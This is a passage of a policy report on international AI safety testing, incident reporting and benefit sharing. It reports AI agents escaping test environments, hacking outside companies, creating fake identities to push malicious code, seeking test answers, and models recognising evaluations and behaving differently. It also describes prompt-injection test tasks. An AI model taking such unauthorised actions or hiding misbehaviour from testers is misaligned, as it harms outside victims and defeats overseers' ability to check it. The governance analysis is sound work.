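A test site has to protect the model from theft and also stop it from acting outside the test environment. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran 122 cybersecurity tests on agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In ten of the runs, about 8 percent, the agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. In the worst case, an agent created false online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no harm outside the tests.

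AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to test the limits of what the models could do, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary use but a good guide to how a testing body should work. A new institute should begin with tests that can't reach the real internet, because even one of the world's most experienced institutes had this trouble.

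Keeping the model on the developer's servers protects the weights, but it lets the developer see the testers' questions. A model trained on those questions would get an inflated score. Testers can reduce this risk by prohibiting the developer in writing from keeping the questions or training on them, and by saving some for a final round. A government site offers more privacy, and CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified settings. Few countries besides the US have such a site, and a developer would want proof that it was secure.

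Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body also check the testers' physical and computer security. Testers would work under confidentiality agreements in controlled environments that limit copying. Those who mishandled secrets could lose their licence and face legal action.

### What the international network has tested

The members of the international network of safety institutes are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The UK became its coordinator when the network changed its name in December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

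In July 2026, NAAIMES published shared guidance for outside testers, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice*. It advises testers to first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. They should avoid tests on which all the best models already score similarly high, and try different instructions to bring out a model's full ability. If they use another AI model to grade the answers, they should compare a sample of its grades with human judgements.

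This guidance is sensible for the easiest kind of test, in which software runs a fixed set of questions and grades the replies. It doesn't cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, or how to interpret results. Those omissions include most of what worried the Security Council in September 2026, so the network's common method isn't yet a basis for approving or rejecting a frontier model.

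The network's members have also run tests together. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, a pilot in November 2024 that tried out joint testing on a single model (International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*). The next two were more ambitious, and the United States took part in neither.

In the second exercise, institutes from eight countries and the EU tested two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). They translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some were requests for help with crimes or for private information, and others were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore ran the tests, an AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language graded them again.

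The third exercise, in Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *International Joint Testing Exercise*, tested AI agents. One part covered cybersecurity, and the other covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In the second part, institutes gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to send someone's money or data to a stranger. A third group was harmless but easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a set of messages when one contains a password.

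| | Multilingual exercise | Agent exercise (fraud and leaks) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | One larger closed model and one smaller open-weight model |
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Size | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language |
| Average share of acceptable results | 85% for one model, 74% for the other | About 46% for the closed model, 23% for the open-weight one |
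| How often the AI grader disagreed with humans | Up to 19%, in Japanese | 15–41%, depending on language and grader |

The models and tasks differed, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. The scores also make the agents' conduct look worse than it was, because an agent could fail some tasks by refusing a harmless request or being unable to work the tools. About 30 percent of the harmless tasks in English ended in technical failure. A score of 46 percent therefore doesn't mean the agent did something harmful in the other 54 percent. The published results come from a single run in each language, and Seah and colleagues caution that a difference of 2 percentage points amounts to about three tasks.

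The findings about method are more reliable. AI graders often approved answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice. Translation caused problems that a team that spoke only English would have missed. Canada's testers found that a prompt meant to invite copyright infringement was harmless under Canadian law, because the copyright on T. S. Eliot's work had expired there. In the multilingual exercise, safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, though English did worse on privacy.

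These exercises are the best existing example for a global body to follow. They needed no secret access, and Kenya contributed its own fraud tasks and graded answers in Kiswahili. But the models tested, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, date from 2024, and governments learned nothing from the tests about the newest models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a government wants to be confident that an agent leaks private data in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. Testers run it 100 times and see no leak. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of a clean result would be 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90 percent. The clean result therefore provides almost no evidence that the agent meets the limit.

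Testers need enough runs that an agent that breaks the limit would be unlikely to finish them all without a failure. For a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 runs, 95 percent confidence means that an agent failing at that rate has at most a 5 percent chance of doing so. Over *n* runs, that chance is 0.999ⁿ, which is at most 0.05 when *n* is at least 2,995, or about 3,000. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives approximately the same number, so for a limit of 1 in a million, testers would need about 3 million runs without a failure.

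A single leak invalidates the result, and testers who plan to allow one failure need roughly 4,750 runs to reach the same conclusion. Passing all 156 tasks in one language of the joint exercise would have shown only that an agent fails less than about once in 50 runs on tasks of that kind.

The runs must also be independent and resemble real use. Asking the same question 3,000 times shows little beyond how the agent handles that question. A person then has to read the results, because AI graders disagreed with people so often in the joint exercise. At ten minutes each, 3,000 records would take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's full-time work, for one risk in one language. A small testing body can do this for a few failures that would be very serious, but not for everything a frontier model might do.

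### Models that recognise a test

The calculation assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. That assumption is getting weaker. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a public account of the model's tests from November 2026, reported more signs than before that the model could detect when it was being evaluated.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 100 real situations but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 99 percent of tests. Testers will see it misbehave in only 1 of 10,000 runs. It has a 74 percent chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure, even though its real failure rate is ten times the government's limit. Running more tests doesn't solve this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate in testing.

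Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In the agent exercise, one agent created false personal details for an official application and remarked that people should use "such simulations responsibly". It might have refused if it had thought the application was real. Seah and colleagues found at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed to know that its surroundings were simulated, and attributed many of them to unrealistic tools.

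More realistic tools would make a test harder for a model to recognise, but the closer a test gets to real systems, the more damage an escaped agent can do. Deeper access is safer. Testers who can read a model's reasoning or examine its internal activity can look for signs that it has recognised the test and give those runs less weight. Records of use after release can show whether the model behaves differently outside tests. Both methods require the developer to provide more than ordinary query access, so a body with only a customer account should be cautious about what it concludes from tests that find no problems.

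### Independent verification organisations

Governments can leave some of the testing to *independent verification organisations*, which are licensed private bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements, somewhat as an auditor checks a company's accounts. California passed a licensing scheme for these organisations in September 2026 but doesn't require anyone to use it. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. A bill in the US Congress would require an assessment every six months.

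Kalkar and colleagues support the idea but think legislators are moving faster than they can design the system. They object that most of the laws focus on frontier models and catastrophes, while a bank or school needs to know whether a particular product works for its own customers or pupils. They would limit each finding to one version of an AI system in one setting. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and a wider remit would mean more work for evaluators. Even so, the limit is reasonable, since a test of a model in an American bank is weak evidence of how it will perform in a clinic in Dhaka.

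Keeping outside testers independent is harder. Developers usually choose and pay them, and Kalkar and colleagues report disputes over publication soon after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed evaluators in September 2026. The few qualified people often know the developers' staff socially and share their views about which risks matter. A licence can forbid evaluators to own developers' shares, but it can't easily prevent these shared views. Training evaluators in Kenya or Brazil might help more than adding another rule about conflicts of interest.

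Kalkar and colleagues would give each reader a different part of the findings:

| Reader | What they would receive |
|---|---|
| The company and the body that oversees evaluators | The full report, including confidential evidence |
| A regulator or court, if the company must correct something | The full report, under the same security rules |
| Whoever settles a dispute | The parts that bear on the dispute |
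| A business that uses the model | Findings about its own use, without the developer's secrets |
| Standards bodies and policymakers | Anonymous results combined from many evaluations |
| The public | A statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limits |

The company could respond to the findings and fix problems before a retest, but it could not suppress findings or remove unresolved disputes from the record. A global body could begin as one of the policymakers in the fifth row. It would learn from anonymous results which failures are common, but a government deciding on a particular model would need the public statement to name the model and version.

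### A testing unit at the UN

Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, thinks the UN should do its own testing. In PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side*, written for the Geneva meetings of July 2026, he complains that the UN deals with the effects of AI but has no presence where companies build it. He asks why two countries should have a safety assurance that the other 191 lack.

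The essay proposes a small permanent evaluation unit, set up through UN80, the UN's current reform programme. The unit would use existing UN resources, such as the International Computing Centre. The UN would then invite developers to extend their existing voluntary agreements with the UK and US governments to the unit. This would not need a treaty or a new agency at the start.

*Staffing.* Fifteen testers at $200,000 each, plus $2 million for computing, would cost $5 million a year. That is more than half of what donors had committed to the UN's Digital Cooperation Fund by March 2026, though a small sum for a group of governments. Recruiting the testers would be harder than funding them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI has attracted excellent engineers while paying less than private companies, but AISI could offer them early access to the best models. A UN unit would have to recruit before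 it had anything comparable to offer.

The computing centre provides IT services to UN agencies, which does little to prepare it to contain an AI agent that tries to escape. A developer would be foolish to send it a model that lacks safeguards. The unit could avoid most of this problem by testing models on the developer's servers, or as a guest at an institute that already has a secure site.

The need for home-state consent is the proposal's greatest weakness. In September, the White House asked to review models before Britain did, although Britain is a close ally whose institute tests models jointly with CAISI. It wanted the first look "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that it also wanted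 time to secure American systems before partners received the models. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) interpreted the later reversal as a softer American stance on international safety work. Washington would still be much more reluctant to approve a unit that might employ Chinese and Russian staff. Even within the network of institutes, CAISI has said that it will "advocate for U.S. interests" (NIST, 2026).

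Accascina replies that the same rivalry seemed to rule out nuclear inspections in 1953, four years before the IAEA began. The comparison is encouraging for founding an agency but less so for gaining access to models, because the nuclear powers still choose which of their own sites the IAEA may inspect.

Accascina argues that developers already submit to tests because a good result is a credential, and that one from the UN would carry weight in more countries and spare them separate national tests. Developers would gain these benefits only if governments accepted the unit's results in place of their own tests, and few governments require any test today. Developers also get help with their security from AISI and CAISI, and a new unit couldn't match that help for years. Even a good institute can be turned down. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic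 had twice declined to submit models to AISI within a month.

National evaluators and regulators could also give more countries some assurance by vouching for models to one another, as Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) recommended in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*. Under their proposal, Britain would rely on credible foreign assurances where it could, but keep the power to act itself in an emergency. Britain and Australia took a step in this direction in May 2026, when their institutes agreed to share research findings and information about frontier capabilities, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks*. Such arrangements are easier to set up than a UN unit, but they would leave out countries that no other country considers worth a bilateral deal.

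The UN unit is still worth starting in a smaller form. It could test public models in languages and settings that the institutes neglect, which needs no one's permission, and explain the institutes' published results to governments that lack their own experts. It could also ask to send staff to work on AISI's tests. If that went well for a year or two, the unit would have people with a record of keeping secrets, and could ask one developer and its home state for early access to one model. If it asked at the start for all the access that the UK and US governments have, it would probably be refused.

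### Checking training and chips

A test of a finished model can't show whether its developer kept a promise to limit training or pause research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 technical means of checking such promises. In general, the tools that a treaty would need most are the least mature. Some of the 20 would work now. Cloud companies, for example, already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, for billing. Meters built into chips still require research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely. If work began in January 2027, the meters would come into general use sometime between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035.

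Software can also identify AI training from a data centre's activity, with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative settings. Even at that accuracy, most of the jobs it flags could be harmless. If 10 of 1,000 computing jobs are training runs, and the software misclassifies 5 percent of each kind of job, it will flag nine or ten real training runs and about 50 harmless jobs. An inspector could use it to decide where to look, but not to accuse anyone. Nobody has systematically tested how well it works against a company that is trying to hide its training runs.

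*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on certain AI research, and says that some aren't ready and others may prove undesirable. Many rely on people, including protected whistleblowers, researchers who are interviewed, and auditors who work full-time inside a company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used a similar arrangement since 1978, stationing resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. Resident auditors need no new hardware, so the developers that have promised to embed evaluators could ask those evaluators to check training records as well as the finished models.

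## Reporting incidents across borders

An auditor inside a company may see a test go wrong, but other developers and foreign governments will hear about it only if somebody reports it. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or escapes its limits, and a *near miss* is one in which it almost does. Companies, scientists and national leaders all asked for shared reporting in September 2026. The idea also has support in China, where Qiao and colleagues, with contributors from Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei, made it one of five priorities for international cooperation.

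Reporting is popular partly because people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree to collect facts. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that evidence from real incidents can help resolve both political and factual disputes. Reporting is also a much smaller burden on a developer than postponing a launch. But each developer benefits mainly from its competitors' reports. Its own reports bring bad publicity and more scrutiny than its quieter rivals face, so a company that supports reporting in principle may still hesitate to report its own accidents.

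A reporting scheme needs rules on what counts as an incident, how soon a company must report it, who receives the report, what stays confidential, and how to protect the people who come forward. In the summer of 2026, developers mostly had to set these rules themselves.

### Who disclosed what in 2026

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into the company's systems. Hugging Face had told the police but didn't know whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) admitted that its own models were responsible. The models had escaped during an internal test of their hacking ability and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test's answers.

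Accounts differ on how quickly OpenAI worked this out. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the unusual activity. *AIPolitics 25*, by Saunders, summarises Reuters reporting that OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to realise it was responsible. By the time OpenAI called Hugging Face, Hugging Face had already called the FBI. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained several inaccuracies but didn't identify them.

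OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its models entered the systems of outside organisations. The company began its search on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity tests that day, and started notifying the three organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed the incidents. Meta and Google later confirmed similar incidents.

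| Company | When it happened | When the company found out | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, the victim | July | Mid-July | 16 July |
| OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face | July | By 21 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Meta, one incident | By late July | Probably late July | 5 August |
| Anthropic, a fourth incident | January | August | 9 September |
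| Google, three incidents | May | Late July | 18 September |

The same contractor, Irregular, had run the tests in which models from Anthropic, Meta and Google got out of their test environments. The models had internet access by mistake. Irregular said it told the affected developers in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google confirmed its incidents about seven weeks later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them.

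Google thought the incidents did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). This view was defensible, because the model stopped once it identified its targets as real, Google made sure the three companies knew, and Irregular fixed the fault. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) adds that Google found no damage and did not consider the behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers intended. But developers who used other contractors could have checked their own tests for the same fault if Google had disclosed the incidents sooner.

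Google's explanation may also be incomplete. In July, Anthropic similarly described its incidents as closer to operational failures than failures of the models. By September, it had concluded that its models had acted recklessly and explained away evidence that the systems were real, and it regretted its earlier confidence. Its first search, of about 141,000 test runs, had also missed the January incident. It then searched 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Outsiders can't tell whether a similar investigation would change Google's account.

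Some of the other disclosures gave little detail. Huo (2026, *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*) called Meta's statement brief and vague, though Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective after investigating. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and announced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The UK's AISI, whose own tests went wrong in July, published an incident report and then, in October, a separate study of why the models had misbehaved (AISI, 2026). Publishing the facts first and the explanation later is a good model for companies too.

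### Deciding what counts and when the clock starts

American state law probably did not require any of these announcements. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define in the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

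Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face attack may not meet these conditions. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, but public accounts don't establish that they deceived anyone, and the attack caused no injuries and only limited financial damage. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside California's disclosure rules. As the title suggests, OpenAI now supports a stronger law. In an August letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal disclosure requirements to be in place before a more serious accident happens.

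A developer often can't tell whether a model deceived anyone until it has investigated, so deception is a poor test of whether to file a first report. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or expose a security failure. "Unexpected" leaves the developer a lot of discretion. A global body could add a simpler rule requiring a report whenever an AI system enters a computer or account that its operators hadn't approved. That rule would cover every incident in the table, but stolen model weights and dangers that don't involve hacking would need separate rules.

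California's 15-day deadline causes another problem. It runs from discovery, so a developer that never examines its test records may have nothing to report. Anthropic's voluntary search exposed it to criticism that a less careful company would have avoided. Arnold and Llerena recommend regular reports on unreleased models, with minimum requirements so that companies can't escape the duty by assessing risks less thoroughly. For example, a developer could state every quarter how many test runs it searched, how it searched them, and what it found.

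### How nuclear, aviation and health authorities report

Governments have agreed on notification rules in three other fields where an accident in one country can hurt people in another.

| | Nuclear accidents | Air accidents | Health emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, under the UN's aviation agency, ICAO | International Health Regulations, as revised in 2005 |
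| What counts | A release of radiation that could affect safety in another country | Accidents and serious incidents, including near misses | Events that meet two of four criteria, such as being unusual or likely to spread abroad; a few diseases always count |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | Notice with minimum delay; preliminary report in 30 days; final report within 12 months if possible | Assessment within 48 hours, then notice within 24 hours |
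| Who hears first | Countries at risk and the IAEA | Countries that registered, operated, designed or built the aircraft; ICAO for larger aircraft | The World Health Organization (WHO) |
| Confidentiality | The reporting state can provide information in confidence | Final report is public; witness statements and cockpit recordings have special protection | WHO generally keeps early notices confidential but can share them when the danger requires it |

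The nuclear convention was a response to Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government made no public announcement until 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power station. Governments finished the convention within five months. It has no penalties, and its record is mixed. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, most likely the Mayak nuclear plant, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no country has accepted responsibility. Anyone with a detector can find radiation, but several victims of the 2026 AI incidents didn't know that a model had been in their systems.

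Aviation has the best rules for learning from an accident. Investigators may work only to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame, although courts can hold separate proceedings. Countries with a stake in the aircraft can send representatives and have their comments added to the final report. Flying has become far safer under this system, though much of the improvement came from better aircraft and training. The country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation, even if it caused the crash. After Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, killing 176 people, it denied doing so for three days and then ran the official investigation.

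The United States also protects people who report near misses in aviation. Pilots and other staff can write to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, which suggests people will describe their own mistakes if they trust the recipient.

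WHO can act on news stories and other unofficial reports without waiting for a government to come forward, and the country concerned must give a first reply within 24 hours when WHO asks about them. On 1 January 2020, WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan that it had learned of from public sources. China replied on 3 January, so the rule did bring an answer, but it came late and WHO had no means of punishing the delay.

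Reporting early can also harm whoever reports. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. A developer that reports an incident quickly could similarly lose customers to a rival that keeps a worse one secret.

In all three fields, the international duty to notify falls on governments. A company tells its national authority, which tells the rest of the world. If AI reporting works the same way, a developer's home government could withhold a report that the developer was willing to send.

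### What already exists for AI

The OECD has done most of the work on a common way to describe AI incidents. In 2024 it published definitions of an AI incident, which involves actual harm, and an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. In February 2025 it published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an event, seven of them mandatory. Governments can use the framework in their own reporting schemes, but it doesn't require any company to report.

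The OECD also runs a public monitor that finds incidents in news stories. According to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, the number of incidents it recorded grew from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Greater press interest in AI probably accounts for some of that growth. The monitor has at least two entries for Meta's incident, both written by AI software. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) finds that no damage occurred, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classifies the same event as harm to property. The monitor helps spot trends, but it can't find incidents that journalists don't know about.

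Given those numbers, a global body would have to be selective. Ten analysts, each taking two working days per report, could handle about 1,100 reports a year, or roughly one in seven of the incidents the monitor recorded in 2024. They could examine serious incidents individually and ask developers for quarterly totals of minor near misses.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more detailed deadlines. A company that signed it must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a serious cybersecurity breach within 5, a death within 10, and most other serious harm within 15. It must then send updates and a final report. The company sends all these reports to the EU's AI Office and the national authorities concerned. As Arnold and Llerena point out, the AI Act lets the Commission and EU countries exchange confidential information with countries that have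 signed suitable agreements. A global body could help smaller countries negotiate one agreement together.

Companies have their own channel in the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No Chinese developers are members. In March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details about how the sharing works, so outsiders can't judge whether it helped in July 2026.

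Competition law makes companies cautious about such exchanges, because a court may treat sharing sensitive business information as a step towards collusion on prices or launches. An incident report could contain such information, for example what an unreleased model can do or how long the incident will delay it. Felstead argues that the possibility of legal action may deter companies from cooperating, even if their fears are unfounded. In 2024 Anthropic asked US regulators to explain what safety cooperation the law allows. Later that year, the regulators withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

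This fear is a weak reason to withhold most incident reports. A warning that a contractor's test environments can reach the internet contains nothing about prices or launch dates. If a report does contain commercial secrets, the company can send it to a public agency, which can remove the secrets and warn the other developers. A global body could do this without rivals exchanging anything directly, and it could include Chinese developers.

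### One incident from discovery to public report

Suppose the network of safety institutes set up a reporting office, and the United States and Brazil joined the scheme. Developers would have to tell victims about an incident within 24 hours and the office within 72. A preliminary report would be due after 30 days and a public one after six months, because models change too quickly to wait a year.

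On Monday, an engineer at an American developer discovers that an unreleased agent left its test environment nine days ago and copied 40,000 patient records from a hospital-software company in São Paulo. Her manager wants to be certain before telling anyone, which is reasonable but can easily lead to late notice. If the reporting clock started when the company confirmed an incident, the manager could postpone its start for weeks. The scheme's clock therefore starts when any employee has good reason to suspect an incident.

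The engineer can also contact the office herself, but she may not be safe from retaliation. According to CalMatters (2025), California protects employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. Because nobody has been hurt, the event may not meet the state's definition of such an incident, so she can't be sure the law protects her. Governments joining the scheme would need to extend their protections to every event it covers.

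On Tuesday, the developer has to warn the Brazilian company. Its lawyers worry that a detailed letter will become evidence in a lawsuit, so they mention only "unusual activity". The company can't find the stolen records from that. To prevent this, member countries could pass laws stating that a first notice is not an admission of fault and that nobody may use it to prove liability. Patients could still sue using other evidence. Complete immunity would encourage developers to be more candid, but patients would bear the losses from the developer's mistake.

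The Brazilian company may also need help to investigate. When Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the attack against it, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model instead. The reporting office could vouch for a victim's investigators so that developers would give them suitable access within hours.

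On Thursday, the notice to the office is due, but the US government orders the developer to keep the agent's hacking methods secret. The office designed its form for such cases, with one part on what happened to the victim and how others can protect themselves, and another on the model's abilities. The developer sends only the first part, and the office records that the US government has withheld the rest.

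A secrecy order covering the whole event would be much worse. The developer would have to obey it, and no voluntary scheme could override it. The office could still accept a report from the Brazilian company and ask Washington to respond within 24 hours, as WHO does with unofficial reports of disease. But this works only if the company knows about the attack, and if the order arrives before Tuesday's letter, Brazil may never find out.

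In the second week, the office warns other developers to check for the same fault. It leaves out the affected developer's name and launch plans, which protects trade secrets and avoids most of the competition-law problem. Rivals may still guess the name because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

On day 30, the developer submits a preliminary report with extracts from the agent's records. The extracts show the agent stopping when it realised the patients were real, but omit two earlier runs in which it didn't stop. An outside investigator needs the complete records to catch this kind of selective disclosure. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to records from outside the period of its incidents, and to let employees share confidential information with METR. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks. The reporting office could use similar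 terms but choose the investigator itself, so that a developer can't look for a lenient one.

The investigator would also ask some of the questions that Arnold and Llerena want developers to answer: how hard it was to escape from the test environment, what the developer had told the agent to do, how the agent's safeguards differed from those on public models, and whether anything similar had happened before. The answers would help other governments judge whether they are dealing with a careless test or a new kind of danger.

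At six months, the public report is due, but the patients are suing and the developer asks the office to wait until the case is over, which could take years. The office publishes on time. It leaves out patients' details and any technical method that attackers could still use, and adds comments from the developer and both governments. If the investigator still lacks some of the records, the report lists what is missing and who withheld it.

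## Sharing money, computing power and access to models

A report about an AI incident helps a country only if the country has people who can act on it. In November 2026 the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Gill added that many countries can't test models that others have built, let alone build their own.

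Governments of such countries therefore ask for *benefit sharing*, an agreed transfer of money, computing power, model access or skills to countries that don't build frontier models. Almost nobody opposes the principle. In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, 86 countries, including the United States and China, declared that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares its benefits. The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* reports that the declaration relied on voluntary initiatives and that critics found it too generic.

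### What the Bridgetown summit asked for

Barbados and the UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. It issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed giving every country a basic level of computing power. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would together set up shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. The article mentions no sums.

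If 15 Caribbean countries together rented 1,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour, running them all year would cost about $17.5 million, or $1.2 million per country. Each country could rent its own 67 chips for the same money, but many would sit idle between projects. With a pool, one country could use several hundred chips for a fortnight and then free them for another. This is a good argument for sharing, but $17.5 million is twice what donors had committed to the UN's Digital Cooperation Fund by March 2026. Guterres has proposed a separate Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building.

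Guterres also asked for a framework for managing AI risks that would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country could apply it. Xinhua reports that he urged governments to develop it within a year, but allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News story, quotes only a call to "begin discussions". Gill had said before the summit that countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Even a voluntary text would be hard to finish in a year, and Guterres's successor will have to keep governments to the timetable.

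Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that a frontier lab should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the lab's models in an emergency. She would make the switch a condition of sale. A government buying software could already put that in its contract, but the switch would stop only the country's own use of a model, not an agent attacking the bank from servers abroad. Using it could also disrupt care if hospitals had come to depend on the model, so the contract should require a tested backup.

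### What each gift costs, and where it could do harm

Money is the simplest thing a company can give, but often not the cheapest for it.

| Gift | Cost to the company | How it could spread danger |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The full amount | Little direct risk |
| Computing time | Small if the chips would be idle, large if paying customers want them | Users could remove a downloadable model's safeguards, or a government could use the chips for surveillance |
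| Cheap access to released models | Running costs, plus sales it would have made at full price | Some misuse, though the company can watch for it and cut users off |
| Early access to unreleased models | Staff time, and perhaps a later launch | A leak could give attackers new abilities before anyone has prepared |
| Local-language work | Wages for speakers and testers, often for a small market | Usually reduces danger, because many safeguards work less well outside English |
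| Training | Staff time | People who learn to test a model for hacking also learn something about hacking |

If a developer gives a million teachers free access and the computing costs $3 a month per teacher, the gift costs $36 million a year. The developer also loses sales, but only to teachers who would otherwise have paid. Free access can also be ordinary marketing. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, one of its cheaper paid plans. An education ministry that accepts a similar offer should get the second year's price in writing before its schools build lessons around the product.

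The regional pools would add little risk of someone training a new frontier model. A data centre with 100,000 chips could reach California's threshold for a frontier model in about a month, while a pool of 1,000 similar chips would need almost eight years. But removing the safeguards from an existing open-weight model takes very little computing, so a pool's operators should know who its users are and keep records of the computing jobs they run, including jobs run by member governments.

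Early access to new models is the most dangerous resource to share and perhaps the one that vulnerable countries need most. If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, a bank in Barbados needs to fix the flaws in its software before criminals can use the model. Giving the model to 190 governments would make a leak very likely. Instead, a safety institute that already has access could run the model on software those countries use, report the flaws to the software's makers, and tell each country when a fix is ready. Poorer countries would get much of the protection without holding the model, though they would have to trust the institute to check their software as carefully as its own country's.

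Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but also that it needed to spread faster in the Global South. Microsoft would profit from that spread. The two statements are compatible if Microsoft helps to pay for local testing of the products it sells, and a government negotiating with the company could ask it to do so.

### Building capacity without frontier models

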